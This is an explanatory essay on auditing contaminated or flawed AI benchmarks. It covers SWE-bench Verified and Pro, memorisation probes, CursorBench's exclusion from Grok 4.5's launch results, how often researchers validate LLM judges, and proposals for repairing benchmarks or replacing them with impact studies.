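An auditor can report a score unchanged if the clean subset gives nearly the same result and the scored systems resemble the systems the claim is about. If J had scored 79% on the private pairs and 78% on the current ones, the published 80% could stand. The clean subset must be large enough to reveal a problem, though. With 50 private pairs, the margin of error would be about 12 points, too wide to detect an inflation of 6 points. A detector that finds nothing is an even weaker reason to report a score unchanged, unless the auditor knows how often it misses real leaks.

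Correcting a score makes sense if leaked test data has raised it but the scored systems are still the kind the claim is about. Suppose a publisher wants J to catch bad summaries from a small, cheap model that writes much like the systems of 2019–2022. The auditor should report 74%, with the published 80% beside it so that readers can connect the two. Subtracting the inflation measured in someone else's experiment from the 80% would be much less reliable.

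The auditor should retire the old score of 74% because it describes summaries by outdated generation systems, while the claim in the record is about current models. The leak doesn't affect the 74%, so correcting for it wouldn't solve this problem. On current summaries J agrees with people 58% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The auditor should also retire a score if there is evidence of a serious leak and no clean subset to measure the leak's effect.

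Retiring a score for one claim doesn't require deleting the benchmark. The publisher with the small model can go on using Harbour News.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented retirement is that of SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task comes from an issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The model gets the issue and the code from before the repair, and writes a change. Hidden tests then check that the change fixes the issue and doesn't break anything that worked before.

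The original 2023 SWE-bench contained many unfair tasks. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, kept 500, and released them in August 2024 (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Developers soon quoted the score in most major model launches. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting the score (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The best result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures reflected limits of the models.

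Often they were not. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct solution with another name fails.
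- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a repair that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that OpenAI chose because they were hard for its model, so it is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best result at the time.

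GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which its description does not specify. The model's written reasoning included the memorized detail that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points of the total score, although the model may have solved some without using memorized information.

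### How OpenAI probed three models for memorised answers

OpenAI then automated the recall prompts. It gave GPT-5 each task's identifier, description, tests and human-written repair, and had it prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much task-specific information the replies contained, from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, another judge model checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed the answer, and OpenAI staff reviewed the published examples.

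All three models reproduced details of at least some tasks, but some of the published examples are stronger evidence of exposure than others. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash returned the gist of the description and the exact new pattern for checking usernames, which is hard to explain without exposure to the task. GPT-5.2 received an identifier and part of a sentence about missing usernames. It produced the right condition, including a check for missing passwords that the hint had not mentioned.

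Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, along with the lines of code below it. Nobody could guess that wording, so the quotation is good evidence that the model knew the project. It is weaker evidence that the model knew the answer, because the human repair deleted those lines. The model could have learned them from any copy of the project's code from before the repair, and it would see them during the test anyway.

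OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen in training, but it doesn't say how many tasks were affected, give results for unseen control tasks or estimate how much scores were inflated. The probes are convincing evidence that answers had leaked, but they don't show how much of the 80.9% came from leaks. The faulty tests are a stronger reason to retire the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI also had a possible commercial motive, because a contaminated benchmark can make competitors' models look better than they are. That is a reason to want task-by-task evidence, but it doesn't change the finding that the tests are faulty.

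### SWE-bench Pro lasted five months as the replacement

OpenAI recommended that developers report SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI, instead of SWE-bench Verified. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, most top models scored above 70% on Verified when Pro launched, while the best two on Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored about 23%. Using memory probes, OpenAI had found fewer and milder leaks in Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete repair word for word.

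In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of Pro's 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public set). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

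If that estimate is right, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%. The top score is 80.3%, so at least 10 points must come from broken tasks. The minimum is about 8 points using the agents' count of broken tasks and about 14 using the engineers' count. A model can pass a broken task by guessing an unstated requirement, remembering the repair, or submitting an incomplete repair that weak tests fail to catch. The engineers found weak tests more often than the agents did. Because overly strict tests lower scores and weak tests raise them, nobody can tell from the total alone whether 80.3% is too high or too low.

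Rescoring the models on the sound tasks would answer this, but outsiders cannot do it. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its findings on both benchmarks without the labels for individual tasks. Ganhotra also found that the launch notes for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 already mentioned signs of memorisation on Pro alongside the advertised scores.

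### Grok 4.5 and CursorBench

A developer can also withdraw one model's score and keep the benchmark. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that on 8 July 2026 SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5, which it had trained with Cursor, a coding start-up it had acquired. Cursor left its own coding benchmark, CursorBench, out of the launch results.

According to the second footnote of Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training data accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's own code, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor called the exact impact "unclear." It had removed the code from the data for future models and was preparing a larger update of the benchmark.

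Keeping the benchmark private did not prevent contamination, because the leak came from material used to build the test. Leaving the score out was the right decision, since there was no estimate of the inflation and no clean subset. However, a caption on Cursor's product page lists CursorBench among Grok 4.5's results without the warning. Cursor has since moved to a new version, CursorBench 4.1, and reports that Grok 4.7 scored 48.6% on it. Readers should not compare that figure with scores on earlier versions.

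### What researchers do in practice

Old metrics and unchecked LLM judges are still common in research on text generation. *Order in the Evaluation Court* (2026) used language models to extract information from 14,171 papers at four conferences between 2020 and 2025, then analysed 3,334 papers on the 30 most common text-generation tasks. BLEU appeared in 87.4% of the machine translation papers, and only 31 of those papers used an LLM judge. More than 40% of the 2025 dialogue papers used one.

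Old test material also remains in use. Before narrowing the collection to those 30 tasks, the researchers counted 303 papers that used CNN/DailyMail, the source of SummEval's articles, and 289 that used the WMT 2014 translation data.

The survey's most striking figure is that fewer than 8% of papers explicitly compare LLM judges with people. It is easy to misread as the share of judge users who validate their judge. The researchers found 433 papers that used both an LLM judge and human evaluation, and 254 of these compared the two:

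254 / 3,334 = 7.6% of all the papers

254 / 433 = 58.7% of the papers with both kinds of evaluation

Many of the 3,334 papers had no judge to validate, especially those from before 2023. Among the papers that used a judge, the share that checked it against people must lie between the two percentages. Some of the others may have relied on a check in an earlier paper, which the survey would not count.

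The figure of 254 is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from a single language model reading the papers with a separate prompt. The researchers checked the main extraction against human readings of 110 papers, and the two agreed in 95% of cases on whether a paper used an LLM judge. They did not check the comparisons with people this way.

In papers that did compare the two, average correlations ranged from 0.47 to 0.71 for overall quality, depending on the measure, and were only about 0.35 for fluency. Researchers who skip this check therefore cannot assume that their judge would have passed it.

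### Publishing the evidence with the score

Researchers who agree that benchmark scores are unreliable disagree about the remedy. Ganhotra wants "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Whoever publishes a score would also have to publish:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed;
- what the tests require without telling the model;
- what the makers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains;
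- a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark.

Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal coding test without disclosing what the test contains or how it was vetted.

An audit trail of this kind would have made it possible to correct the Pro result. It takes a lot of work, since five reviews of each of the 286 flagged tasks come to 1,430 reviews, but the benchmark's makers need to do this only once, and every user of the score benefits. The developer's hold on most of the evidence about leaks is a harder problem, because outsiders can demand the record but cannot fill in the training-data rows themselves. For text generation, the trail would also need the dates of the scored systems, which Ganhotra's list for coding leaderboards does not include.

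Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a related effort to work with benchmark organisations on correcting or removing flawed benchmarks. Both proposals assume that a well-maintained benchmark is worth having.

### When the ranking survives

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist and author of a new book on benchmarks, also thinks they are worth repairing. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) sums up his view as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". His main argument in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) is that benchmarks have been useful mainly for ranking models. Accuracy figures change even between similar datasets, but the order of the models often stays the same.

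The classic evidence comes from ImageNet, a test of image recognition. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* describes how Recht and colleagues built a fresh test set in 2019. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed. Someone could therefore have relied on the old scores to pick the best model, though not to promise customers the same accuracy.

A surviving ranking therefore supports the claim that one model is better than another at this kind of task, but not that a model gets 80% right, has reached human level or has passed a safety threshold. Xiao and Cheng found that the ranking of 47 language models barely changed on reworded items, which suggests that rankings can survive for language models too.

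It fails when models have had unequal exposure. Suppose a second judge, K, scores 77% on the public pairs of Harbour News and 76% on the private ones. J's 3-point lead on the public pairs disappears on the private ones, where J trails by 2 points. That difference is too small to prove that K is better.

Hardt acknowledges that language models make the problem worse, because some have had far more training on a task than others. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish this from contamination in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Training on a type of question is legitimate, but it distorts comparisons between models. Hardt's remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same task data before testing it, so that all are equally prepared.

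The remedy seems to make rankings more consistent. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) replaced the fine-tuning with a form of reinforcement learning that needs no task training data. Before this preparation, the models' rankings on two maths tests, GSM8K and MathQA, were quite different from each other. Afterwards, the two rankings were much more alike.

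Giving models equal practice does not remove the effect of leaked answers, and it may bring that effect back. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment, the effect of a leak faded during earlier training, but fine-tuning revived it. Hardt's method therefore still needs clean test items. It also requires training each model, which outsiders often cannot do with commercial ones.

The argument about rankings is even weaker when the benchmark tests evaluators. The ImageNet retest used new pictures of the same kind, whereas an outdated meta-evaluation benchmark contains a different kind of text from the text an evaluator will score. On AggreFact, the ranking of evaluators changed considerably between the oldest and newest summaries, even without a leak.

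LLM judges cannot fully replace new human ratings either. Hardt writes that when the models under test are at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction of the judge's scores can at most halve the number of human ratings needed.

### Measuring effects instead of scores

Ehud Reiter would put less effort into benchmarks. In *Future of NLG evaluation*, Reiter agrees that experiments need to be more rigorous and lists data contamination among their faults, but argues that even a sound benchmark score is a poor guide to how useful a system will be in practice. Reiter wants more impact studies, which measure what changes when people use a system; more qualitative studies, which examine a small number of cases closely; and more safety studies, which look for the worst outcomes instead of the average.

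A hospital that wants software to draft discharge letters could give it to half its wards, chosen at random, and compare how long doctors spend on letters and how many mistakes reach patients between the two groups. Leaked references could not inflate the result, and the letters would come from the system the hospital plans to use.

Koyejo's distinction between a compass and a certificate explains much of the disagreement. Developers need a compass, a rough signal of whether a change is an improvement, and a mistake usually leads to some wasted work. A hospital or a regulator needs something closer to a certificate, because a wrong decision can harm patients or the public. Hardt's defence of rankings applies mainly to development, and Reiter's criticism applies mainly to decisions by hospitals and regulators.

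Reiter concedes that impact studies take more time, money and planning than benchmarks, and hopes for wide adoption only by 2035. They can also become outdated, because a developer may replace a model before a trial of it has finished. Qualitative findings, such as doctors no longer checking letters that read well, may last longer. The hospital also cannot run a trial of twenty models, so it still needs a cheap way to choose one or two to try. A ranking on recent, unseen letters would be enough.
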